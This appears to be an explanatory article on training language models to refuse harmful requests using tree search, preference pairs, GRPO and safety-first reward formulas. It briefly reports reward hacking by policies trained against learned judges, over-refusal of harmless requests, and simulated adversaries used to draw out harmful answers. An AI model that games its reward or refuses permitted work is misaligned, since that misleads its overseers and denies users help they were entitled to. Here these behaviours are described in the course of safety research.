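# Tree search and branch sampling for refusal and safety training of language models

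## What the method is and what it borrows from game-playing programs

Tree search for refusal training identifies which steps in a conversation, or in a language model's reasoning, lead towards a harmful answer, and trains the model on the result. The training software stops partway through a conversation, samples several continuations from that point, runs each one to its end and scores the endings. It then scores each early step by how well its continuations generally end. Go-playing programs have chosen their moves in much this way since 2006, while most of the safety experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

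### What refusal training teaches

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down some requests and answer the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally did this for the models behind ChatGPT. The model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. The training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a second model with access to the written safety policy filters out unsafe example responses, and the model being trained imitates the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well.

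Refusals can be very uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 study of how models decline requests, counted 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, a fixed form it treats as a template. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Deciding which requests to refuse is harder, because a model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues found that this decision can be sensitive to small changes in wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to a neutrally worded question, then refused a request for the same information when the wording hinted slightly more at bad intent.

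OpenAI addressed this in GPT-5 by scoring the response's content instead of the user's apparent intent. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe response gets no reward however helpful it is. Both scores still depend only on the prompt and the final response, which leaves a problem that better scoring of the final response does not solve.

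### Why one finished answer says little about its steps

Suppose a model reasons in four steps about a request to get into an email account. It restates the request in step 1, accepts the user's claim that the account is theirs in step 2, lists ways in during step 3, and writes the instructions in step 4. The final answer is harmful, so it gets a score of 0. The score doesn't show that the mistake was in step 2, so training makes all four steps less likely, including step 1, which was fine.

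This is the credit assignment problem. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes it precisely for outcome supervision, where the learner has a record of what happened at each step but no label for whether the step was correct, so all evidence about the steps has to come from the final result. More finished answers help, but slowly, because answers that a model writes independently tend to diverge starting with the first sentence, and few of them contain the same step 2 for comparison.

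Branching directly compares how often answers end safely before and after a given step. Suppose that eight of ten continuations sampled just after step 1 end safely, but only two of ten sampled just after step 2 do. The share of safe endings has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, which is good evidence that step 2 introduced the problem. This comparison requires generating and judging twenty extra answers, but no person has to label a step.

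This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next piece of text. The two stopping points are nodes, which are partial conversations or answers from which the policy writes several continuations. Each continuation is a branch, and one that reaches a final answer is a rollout. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are value estimates, each the average score of the rollouts that pass through a node.

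The scores come from a judge, which can be any model that rates a response for safety or helpfulness. Some judges are general-purpose language models given written instructions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), for instance, used GPT-4o to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals (which offer an alternative without answering). It validated this judge against another company's model on 270 responses.

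Other judges are reward models, which are trained on data to output a single number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. People compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The reward model is then fitted on the assumption that the probability of preferring response 1 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

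A process reward model scores unfinished answers, so it could in principle detect a mistake at step 2 straight away. The idea has good evidence behind it in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on either step-by-step labels or whole-solution labels, then had each pick the best of 500 solutions. The models trained on step-by-step labels did better at every dataset size. These labels take a lot of work to produce, since an expert or a formal checker has to go through every step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, though it allows that others might make them work. It describes three further problems: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to check automatically whether a step is right, and a policy trained against such a model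 ends up reward hacking, meaning that it finds text which scores well without being good.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which outcome rewards are sparse but dependable when the final check is trustworthy, while process reward models give finer feedback but can be biased because they are themselves learned. Tree search falls somewhere between the two, since it scores individual steps but computes those scores entirely from verdicts on finished answers. Researchers also use tree search to generate training data for process reward models without human labels, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

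### The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search

Ten rollouts from every node would be affordable in a four-step example and hopeless in a large tree. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a way of spending rollouts where they are most informative. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. The algorithm repeats a cycle of four phases until its budget runs out:

1. Selection. Starting from the root, which here is the opening prompt, the search moves down the tree. At each node it takes the branch with the highest selection score, and it stops on reaching a node that still has room for new branches.
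2. Expansion. The policy writes one or more new continuations from that node, and the search adds them to the tree.
3. Rollout. From a new node the policy carries on to a final answer, and the judge gives that answer a score $r$.
4. Backup. The search adds the score to every node on the path back to the root. Each of those nodes raises its visit count $n$ by one and moves its value estimate $v$ to the new average, $v + (r - v)/n$.

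The literature often calls the last two phases simulation and backpropagation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, point out that search in board games alternates between two players with opposed aims, while search over text usually explores the choices of a single writer, and a task-specific reward replaces the win or loss.

The selection score does most of the work. The standard rule is to take the branch with the largest value of

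$$v + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $v$ is the branch's value estimate, $n$ is the number of times the search has taken that branch, $N$ is the number of times it has visited the node the branch leaves from, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $c$ is a constant that the experimenter picks. The first term favours branches that have done well. The second is a bonus for branches with few visits, whose low averages may be bad luck. A branch that the search has never tried goes first, since $n = 0$ would make the bonus infinite.

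Take a node with two branches. Branch A has a value of 0.6 after 10 visits, and branch B has 0.5 after 3 visits, so $N = 13$ and $\ln N \approx 2.565$. With $c = 1$:

- A scores $0.6 + \sqrt{2.565/10} \approx 0.6 + 0.506 = 1.106$
- B scores $0.5 + \sqrt{2.565/3} \approx 0.5 + 0.925 = 1.425$

The search picks B, even though A has the higher average. Suppose the new rollout through B scores 0. B's average falls to 0.375 over 4 visits and its selection score to about 1.19, which is still above A's 1.11, so the search picks B again. If that rollout also scores 0, B's selection score drops to about 1.04, below A's 1.12, and the search returns to A. With $c$ below roughly 0.24, the search would have picked A in the first place.

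The rule comes from *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, in which Kocsis and Szepesvári named their algorithm UCT. They borrowed it from the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, balancing the machine that looks best against those with too few plays to judge. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each play is independent, then with $c = \sqrt{2}$, the probability that a machine's average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus after $t$ plays across all machines is at most $t^{-4}$. The same bound applies to the probability that the average falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus.

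Inside a tree, the value of a branch drifts as the search below it improves. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that a suitably larger bonus can allow for this drift. In a tree of limited depth with a fixed number of actions at each node, the chance of choosing the wrong action at the root then shrinks to zero as rollouts accumulate. They also tested the rule on artificial two-player games, averaging over 200 random trees with 200 runs on each. UCT found the correct move after about as many evaluations as alpha-beta search, the classical method of chess programs, while sampling the moves evenly levelled off at a substantial error rate.

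Two assumptions in that work fit language poorly. UCT gains its advantage by revisiting states, and the paper notes that it performs no better than unselective sampling when few states recur. A policy that writes freely almost never produces the same paragraph twice, so a search over text has to fix a small set of sampled branches at each node and treat those as the available moves. The guarantee then covers only the best of the sampled branches, not the best text the model could have written. The theorem also assumes that the rewards are correct, so "best" means best according to whatever does the scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that MCTS was hard to carry over from chess because text offers a far larger space to search and because a model that predicts the value of partial answers was hard to train.

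### How AlphaZero trained on its own search

MCTS on its own chooses a move and then discards the results of its search. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the search to train the player. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started from a neural network with random weights and gave it only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$.

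Before each move in a training game, the program ran 800 simulations from the current position. It favoured moves with few visits and high average values, as in UCT, and also moves to which the network gave a high probability. When a simulation reached a new position, the program used the network's estimate of the result, $v$, instead of playing random moves to the end of the game. The visit counts from these simulations gave a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which are generally better than $\mathbf{p}$, the probabilities the network gives without looking ahead. The program drew its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, did the same for the other side, and played on until the game ended with a result $z$ of +1, 0 or −1.

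Training then adjusted the network's settings $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's predicted result towards the actual one. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, so that the network learns to choose immediately the moves that previously took 800 simulations to find. The third keeps the network's settings from growing too large (this $c$ is unrelated to the one in the selection rule). The next search starts from the improved network and looks further ahead, which gives the network better move probabilities to learn from.

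In chess this loop ran for 44 million games over nine hours, on thousands of specialised processors. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about four hours, and the finished version did not lose a game in a 100-game match against it. Silver and colleagues suggest that one reason the averaging in MCTS suits a neural network is that the network's errors on individual positions tend to cancel over a large part of the tree, whereas classical chess search passes the largest error up to the top. Errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low, and a safety judge's errors may not vary in this way.

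Language-model researchers have adopted this general pattern. They run the search during training and turn what it finds into training data. The trained policy keeps some of the benefit of search but can answer without searching.

### Moving the results into the policy: DPO and GRPO

AlphaZero could train its network to copy the search's results move by move because a program can list the possible moves, and its chess network covers 4,672 of them. There are too many possible next sentences to list, so work on language models tends to use training methods that need only a few sampled texts and some indication of which were better.

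Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, works from pairs. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\rho(y)$ is a ratio: the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ after the prompt, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before this training gives to it. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the policy to that copy. At the start the two models agree, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If the policy then makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round get the most weight.

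DPO needs no separate reward model, which saves a stage of training. In its original form, it trains on pairs of whole responses that people have compared. A tree provides step-level preference pairs, in which $x$ is the text up to a node, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two continuations of that node, and $y_w$ has the higher value estimate. Both continuations share everything before the node, so the comparison concerns only what comes after it.

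Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses scores where DPO uses pairs. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the judge gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update and penalises drift from a reference model. Suppose four answers to a harmful request get safety scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the three safe answers each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the harmful one gets about −1.73.

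GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization, which trains a second large model to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory but requires many more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers for each question and *DeepSeek-R1* drew 16.

GRPO has two limitations that make trees attractive. The first is that, in its basic form, every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so the harmless step 1 in the email example is penalised as much as step 2. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant in which a process reward model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on, but this brings back all the difficulties of process reward models. The second limitation is that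 a group provides no training signal when every answer earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points this out for mathematics problems that a model always or never solves. A policy that already refuses most harmful requests will produce many such groups. Useful signal comes from the points where some continuations end safely and others do not, and tree search can be used to find those points.

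### Where the comparison with games breaks down

The rules of chess determine whether a finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, but there is no comparable set of rules for deciding whether a finished conversation was safe. *DeepSeek-R1* used fixed rules to score mathematics and code answers, by checking the final result or running test cases, and kept learned reward models out of that part of the training because policies learn to exploit them. It had no such rules for safety, so it used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues finds that tree search is most effective where a reliable check on the final answer exists, and that it typically adds little to a strong ordinary baseline on open-ended writing without such a check. Refusal training is much closer to the open-ended case because the value estimates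 in its trees are averages of scores from a judge that can be wrong.

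## Choosing the branch points and who plays the user

The designer of a tree for refusal training has to decide how much text lies between one node and the next because, unlike chess, text has no ready-made moves to branch on. If the tree covers a conversation, the designer also has to decide who writes the user's turns.

### From single tokens to whole turns

The smallest unit is the token. Branching there can isolate the exact word at which an answer turns from declining to complying, but an answer may have hundreds of tokens, and most of them barely change how it ends. Small differences also take many rollouts to measure. Telling a node with 50% safe endings from one with 45% takes about 800 rollouts from each before the gap is twice its standard error, whereas ten from each were enough to show the drop from 0.8 to 0.2 in the email example. *ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes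 methods that need fewer rollouts because they branch only at tokens where the policy is very uncertain about what to write next.

A reasoning step is a larger and usually more meaningful unit. In step 2 of the email example, the model accepts the user's claim to own the account. A person could identify this mistake, and the search can correct it by preferring a continuation that questions the claim. But it is hard to decide where one step ends and the next begins, as *DeepSeek-R1* found with process reward models.

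Boundaries are easier to find for agents, models that act by running commands or calling other programs. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes each complete agent step a node, and reports that sharing the early steps between branches reduces the amount of generated text and the number of tool calls. Such a tree can steer the policy away from a harmful action, like deleting a file, at the point where it chose the action. But each branch needs its own copy of the environment as it was at the node.

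In a conversation, the natural unit for branching is the turn, meaning one reply from the model together with the user's response. Branching by turn lets the search correct a reply that was harmless in itself but led to a harmful answer three turns later. The rollouts are long, because each plays out the rest of the conversation, and the feedback is coarse. Cao and colleagues give every token in a reply the same credit, so their training cannot reward a good opening sentence while penalizing a bad closing one.

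### What shared beginnings save

A tree for a three-turn conversation with two branches at each turn has 2 first turns, 4 second turns and 8 third turns, which makes 14 generated turns and 8 complete dialogues. Sampling 8 dialogues separately takes 8 × 3 = 24 turns, so the tree needs about 42% fewer. The dialogues in the tree are more alike than separate ones would be, which makes an average over them noisier.

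With $b$ branches at each of $d$ turns, the tree needs $b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$ turns, while sampling the same number of dialogues separately needs $d\,b^d$. At eight turns, the limit in Cao and colleagues' experiments, two branches per turn produce 256 dialogues from 510 turns instead of 2,048. The saving rises to 75%, but the tree needs 36 times as many turns as the three-turn tree.

A model has to process the conversation so far before it can add to it. Software that keeps the results in memory does this only once for all $N$ continuations of a node, which saves further computation. Cao and colleagues put this saving at $(N-1)(2\phi x + 4\theta x^2)$, where $x$ is the length of the shared text in tokens, and $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the numbers of parameters in the model's linear layers and its attention mechanism. The squared term makes the saving grow faster than the length of the shared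 text, so it is largest late in a long conversation.

Long dialogues still need a tree that takes less compute than the full one. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model on trees that extend only one branch at each turn. The model writes several replies and continues each one for a few messages with a simulated patient, and an evaluator scores the results. The best and worst replies become a step-level preference pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation then continues from the best reply, so compute grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. Looking five messages ahead gave a final score of 3.98 in the best of seven training rounds, against 3.78 with no look-ahead and 3.45 for the untrained model. The gain from looking ahead was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and GPT-3.5 both played the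 patients and did the scoring.

If the search always continues from the best reply, few conversations in the tree will contain a serious mistake by the model, so the model gets little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) instead picks at random which node to continue from. It also looks further ahead from early turns than from late ones, which keeps the tree's growth polynomial in the number of turns.

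### Nodes whose branches all end alike

When every rollout from a node gets the same score, the node provides no training signal for GRPO, as with any group of equal scores, and no pair of better and worse continuations for DPO.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a simple formula for the chance of avoiding this. If each rollout from a node ends well with probability $v$, independently of the others, the probability that $m$ rollouts include both a good and a bad ending is

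$$1 - v^m - (1-v)^m$$

| Chance that one rollout ends safely | Mixed endings in 4 rollouts | Mixed endings in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 88% | more than 99% |
| 0.80 | 59% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 15% |

A model that has already had some safety training will be near the bottom of this table for openly harmful requests, and also for plainly harmless ones, which it nearly always answers. Most of the contrast should come from borderline requests, which the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

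A trainer who followed the formula strictly would therefore drop most of the clear cases. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a model learns little from a problem it always solves. In refusal training it is risky, because training on borderline requests can also shift behaviour on the clear ones, and nobody will notice if the clear ones are no longer in the sample. A harmful answer to an openly harmful request also matters more than its rarity suggests. It makes sense to put most rollouts on borderline prompts and reserve a smaller, fixed share for clearly harmful and clearly harmless ones. The harmless prompts help only if the score penalises unnecessary refusals, because a score for safety alone would give full marks to both answering and refusing.

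### Where to spend extra branches

The simplest rule is to give every node the same number of branches. TRACE instead trains a small predictor of $v$ to decide how many rollouts each prompt gets and then where to add new branches along them. The choice of branch points depends on how the original rollout ended. Suppose the predictor gives a node a 0.8 chance of ending safely. If the rollout through it ended harmfully, the probability that at least one of two new branches ends differently is $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. If the rollout ended safely, the probability is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Extra branches therefore go to rollouts that ended harmfully when the predictor expected a safe ending, which suits safety training.

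Zou and colleagues tested this on mathematics, question answering and function calling. On mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of useful prompts, those with mixed endings, rose from 26.8% under GRPO to 60.6%, but accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 71.1%.

ATPO, short for adaptive tree policy optimization, looks for uncertainty in the value estimates. It uses a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished conversation. At each node the policy writes four candidate replies, the simulated user responds, and the critic values the four resulting conversations. The software then calculates

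$$U = \alpha U_1 + (1-\alpha)U_2$$

where $U_1$ is the gap between the critic's value for the node and the average of the four new values, $U_2$ is the variance of those four values, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Suppose the critic gives a node a value of 1.5. If the four replies lead to values of 3, 3, 0 and 0, the average matches the prediction but the variance is large, because the choice of reply matters a great deal. If all four lead to 0, the variance is zero but the critic was badly wrong about the node. Both are reasons to look closer. After rescaling the variance against past samples, ATPO keeps all four branches when $U$ exceeds a threshold of 1.5. Otherwise it keeps one at random, apart from a small chance (10%, for example) of keeping all four anyway. The tree stops branching at 128 endings.

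The experiments used medical cases with multiple-choice answers. The model started with incomplete information and could question a simulated patient before answering. It received a reward of 3 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. On the MedQA test set, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 57.9% with GRPO, 61.8% with a fixed tree that always branched in two, and 64.1% with ATPO. Most of ATPO's gain over GRPO therefore came from using a tree at all. On another test set, MedMCQA, the fixed tree did slightly better than ATPO (54.7% against 53.7%). ATPO trained faster, taking 2.2 hours to match the best accuracy of proximal policy optimization, against 3.2 for the fixed tree and 4.9 for GRPO.

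In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) branch from attempts that are going well. Their method starts four attempts at a task and scores the unfinished ones at regular intervals, using a process reward model, a prompted judge or a simple measure of progress. The highest-scoring attempts each split in two, middling ones continue, and those far below the median stop. The method uses the scores only for these choices, and training still uses the final result. The stopped attempts stay in the training group as examples of failure. Removing them lowered the share of problems solved on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 27.2% to 25.8%.

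That 27.2% compares with 22.2% for GRPO and 24.8% for a tree with random branching. The lead over random branching is 12 problems out of 500, and it disappeared when scoring every 15 turns instead of every 13 lowered the result to 23.4%. On FrozenLake, a simple navigation game, the method's advantage was clearer for the smallest model, which succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% with random branching.

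Neither ATPO nor process-reward-informed tree rollout was tested on refusal, and process-reward-informed rollout may transfer badly. Success is rare in difficult software tasks, so branching from a promising attempt is likely to produce both successes and failures. In refusal training, however, safe endings are common, and branching from an attempt that looks safe will probably produce more of them. A refusal tree would have to branch where the policy is uncertain. The exact measure of uncertainty may not matter much, since *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) found similar average scores for three ways of choosing nodes for search agents.

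### Who writes the user's turns

Using a fixed script for the user's half of a dialogue takes the least compute. Every branch gets the same user messages, so differences between endings come only from the policy. But the script doesn't adapt to the model's replies. If the model refuses in turn 2 and the next scripted message thanks it for the instructions, the rest of that branch makes no sense.

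Simple rules can work better for simulating the user when the user only has to supply facts. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) runs its tree search against a program that looks up the user's answers, and saves a language-model user for the final test so that the search cannot adapt to it. Cao and colleagues' simulated patient is a language model, but it may answer only from a list of facts. Replacing it at test time with a different, larger model left accuracy almost unchanged. The replacement played the same narrow role, so this is limited evidence that the method would work with other kinds of users.

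A simulated ordinary user has more freedom, and current ones are not very lifelike. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Simulators also gave more information up front and complained less. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

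These differences carry over to the trained model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. Training against a model told to play a user had no measurable benefit, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time. Training against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages raised this to 58.1%. The first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the simulated user it was trained against, but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one.

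Fine-tuning a model to imitate users does not fully solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that four models trained to imitate users or people resembled real customers less closely than the best general-purpose models did, and suspect that the fine-tuned models struggled to follow complex instructions. A simulator for refusal training has to follow instructions to pursue a specified aim while also writing like a person.

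None of these studies measured refusal, but simulated users who behave unlike real people could distort refusal training. If they state their purpose fully in the first message, the policy would learn to judge requests by explanations that real people often leave out. If they accept every refusal politely, it would get no practice with users who argue. Predictable users also distort the search, because when only the model's turns vary between rollouts, the outcome from a node looks more certain than it would be with real people.

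A simulated adversary is a model that tries to obtain a harmful answer and adjusts its approach to the policy's replies. It can find failures that ordinary users would very rarely cause, so it can produce mixed endings where there would otherwise be almost none. However, a policy trained against one adversary may adapt only to that adversary's habits, much as Suh and colleagues' assistant adapted to its role-playing user. If every persistent user in training is hostile, the policy can also score perfectly by refusing anyone who persists, so the training set also needs persistent users with harmless aims.

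Suh and colleagues propose, among other remedies, branching short simulated continuations from real conversations. A tree built this way would have a real exchange at its root, and the simulator would write only the few turns below it.

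## Scoring the end of each branch

When a rollout ends, the judge has to score the answer for safety and for usefulness to the person who asked. Backup passes a single number up the tree, so the designer has to combine the two scores, and the formula determines which endings the search favors.

### Adding the two scores

The obvious formula is a weighted sum. Li, Zhao and Liu (2025), in *VisuoAlign*, used one to train models that answer questions about images. Their tree search tries out changes to a prompt, such as inserting a safety check, and gives each resulting state the reward

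$$r = \alpha \cdot \text{Safe} + \beta \cdot \text{Comp}$$

where Safe measures safety, Comp measures how well the state serves the task, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

When the safety and helpfulness scores are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose both scores run from −1 to 1, with weights $\alpha = 1$ for safety and $\beta = 2$ for helpfulness. A fully safe but not very helpful refusal, with scores of 1 and −0.5, gets $1 - 1 = 0$. A detailed harmful answer, with scores of −1 and 1, gets $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the search ranks it higher.

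Giving safety more weight corrects this case. If the judge's only safety scores are −1 and 1, any $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$ puts every safe answer above every harmful one. With graded scores, no fixed pair of weights is enough. To rank a useless answer with a safety score of 0.1 above a very helpful one with −0.1, $\alpha$ must be more than ten times $\beta$, and a narrower gap in safety needs a larger ratio. A sum also gives the most detailed harmful answer the highest reward among harmful answers, and no choice of positive weights prevents this.

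The VisuoAlign paper gives no values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so we can't tell how its reward would treat these cases. On one benchmark, training reduced the share of successful attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model from 78% to 33%, or to 55% when random sampling replaced the tree search. But all the reported measures concern safety, so the results don't show whether the model still answered harmless requests. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The attack success rate and the safety rate add up to 100% for the untrained model, as one would expect, but to 125% for the trained model (33% and 92%).

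*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) adds together a safety score, a helpfulness score, a penalty for refusing harmless requests, and a small bonus for asking the user fewer clarifying questions. Safety is meant to dominate strictly. Because it is a yes-or-no score, it does so if its weight is larger than the most the other terms can add up to. In an earlier version, which took its reward from systems built for other purposes, the bonus discouraged the model from asking questions at exactly the points where the request was risky.

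### A formula that puts safety first

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, began with the properties that a reward should have and worked out which formulas have them. STAIR trains a model to reason about risks before it answers, using a tree whose nodes are reasoning steps. Each final answer gets a helpfulness score $H$ and a safety score $S$, both between −1 and 1, with $S$ positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. The reward $R(H, S)$ should have three properties:

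1. Safety as priority. Every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe answer.
2. Dual monotonicity of helpfulness. Being more helpful raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one.
3. Degeneration to a single objective. There is a safety score $C_1$ such that, among answers with that score, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness. There is also a helpfulness score $C_2$ such that, among answers with that score, differences in reward equal differences in safety. The search then behaves like ordinary MCTS when only one of the two qualities varies.

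The theorem adds an assumption, that the rate at which reward changes with helpfulness depends only on safety: $\partial R/\partial H = F(S)$ for some continuous function $F$. It also takes $R$ to be twice differentiable and $C_1$ to be nonzero. Under these conditions, the rewards with the second and third properties are exactly those of the form

$$R = S + F(S)\,(H - C_2) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant, $F(C_1) = 1$, $F(0) = 0$, and $F(S)$ otherwise has the same sign as $S$.

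The proof starts by integrating the assumption over $H$, which gives $R = F(S)\cdot H + G(S)$, where $G$ depends only on safety. If $S$ is fixed at $C_1$, the difference in reward between two answers is $F(C_1)(H_1 - H_2)$. The third property requires this to equal $H_1 - H_2$, so $F(C_1) = 1$. If $H$ is fixed at $C_2$, the same property requires $C_2 \cdot F(S) + G(S)$ to equal $S$ plus a constant, so $G(S) = S - C_2 \cdot F(S) + c$. Adding this to $F(S)\cdot H$ gives the formula above, and the second property then determines the sign of $F$.

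Zhang and colleagues choose the simplest case, with $F(S) = S$, $C_1 = 1$, $C_2 = -1$ and $c = 0$:

$$R = S\cdot H + 2S = S(H + 2)$$

This formula also has the first property, which the theorem doesn't cover. Since $H$ is between −1 and 1, $H + 2$ is between 1 and 3, so $R$ has the same sign as $S$. Safe answers therefore get positive rewards and unsafe answers get negative ones. With $F(S) = S$ and $C_2 = 0$, the reward would be $S(H + 1)$, and a completely useless answer would get 0 whether it was safe or not. Any negative $C_2$ avoids this, and −1 leaves the widest margin.

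The table compares this reward with the weighted sum from the earlier example.

| Final answer | $S$ | $H$ | Weighted sum $S + 2H$ | STAIR $S(H+2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Safe, less helpful | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Harmful and useless | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Harmful and detailed | −1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Yuan and colleagues describe a reward for GPT-5 that multiplies safety by helpfulness, which can give partial credit to borderline answers. The safety score is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for borderline cases. An answer with a safety score of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 1 gets 0.5, which beats a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness of 0.4. A safe answer with no helpfulness gets 0, the same as a clear violation. A good refusal can still earn a high reward, because the helpfulness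 score gives credit for explaining the refusal and offering safe alternatives.

STAIR's rewards range from −3 to 3, which affects the search as well as the ranking. The bonus for rarely visited branches, scaled by a constant $c$, has to be large enough to compete with differences in value. Kocsis and Szepesvári's guarantee used $c = \sqrt{2}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1, equivalent to about 8.5 on STAIR's scale, which is six times as wide. Zhang and colleagues set $c$ to 1.5, so their search stops exploring branches with poor early results much sooner than that guarantee allows for. Changing the reward formula in a working system therefore requires adjusting $c$ too.

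### Why the priority fails for averages

STAIR's formula guarantees that any safe answer scores higher than any harmful one. But a node's value estimate is an average, so good answers can offset bad ones. For example, if 70% of the rollouts through node A end in safe and helpful answers worth 3, and 30% end in harmful and useless answers worth −1, the node's value is $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 1 = 1.8$. If every rollout through node B ends in a safe answer worth 1.5, the search would favor A. A step-level preference pair made from the two would then train the policy towards A's step, even though 30% of the rollouts through it end in harmful answers.

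If harmful answers score −1, A stays ahead until they make up 37.5% of its endings. If the harmful answers are detailed and score −3, A loses its lead at 25%, which is still far more harm than any developer would accept.

The same problem occurs in constrained training, which maximises helpfulness while keeping a measure of harm, the cost, below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023) notes that it is hard to guarantee safety for every possible response, so it limits the expected cost instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues call the resulting failure "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the second response is unsafe. They also took a model whose average cost already met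 the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe, and found that further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero, so that a very safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. The two costs in the example become 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the model fails the test. In the same experiment, this change reduced the number of unsafe responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) similarly objects to limits on averages, and points out that safety in each case is essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

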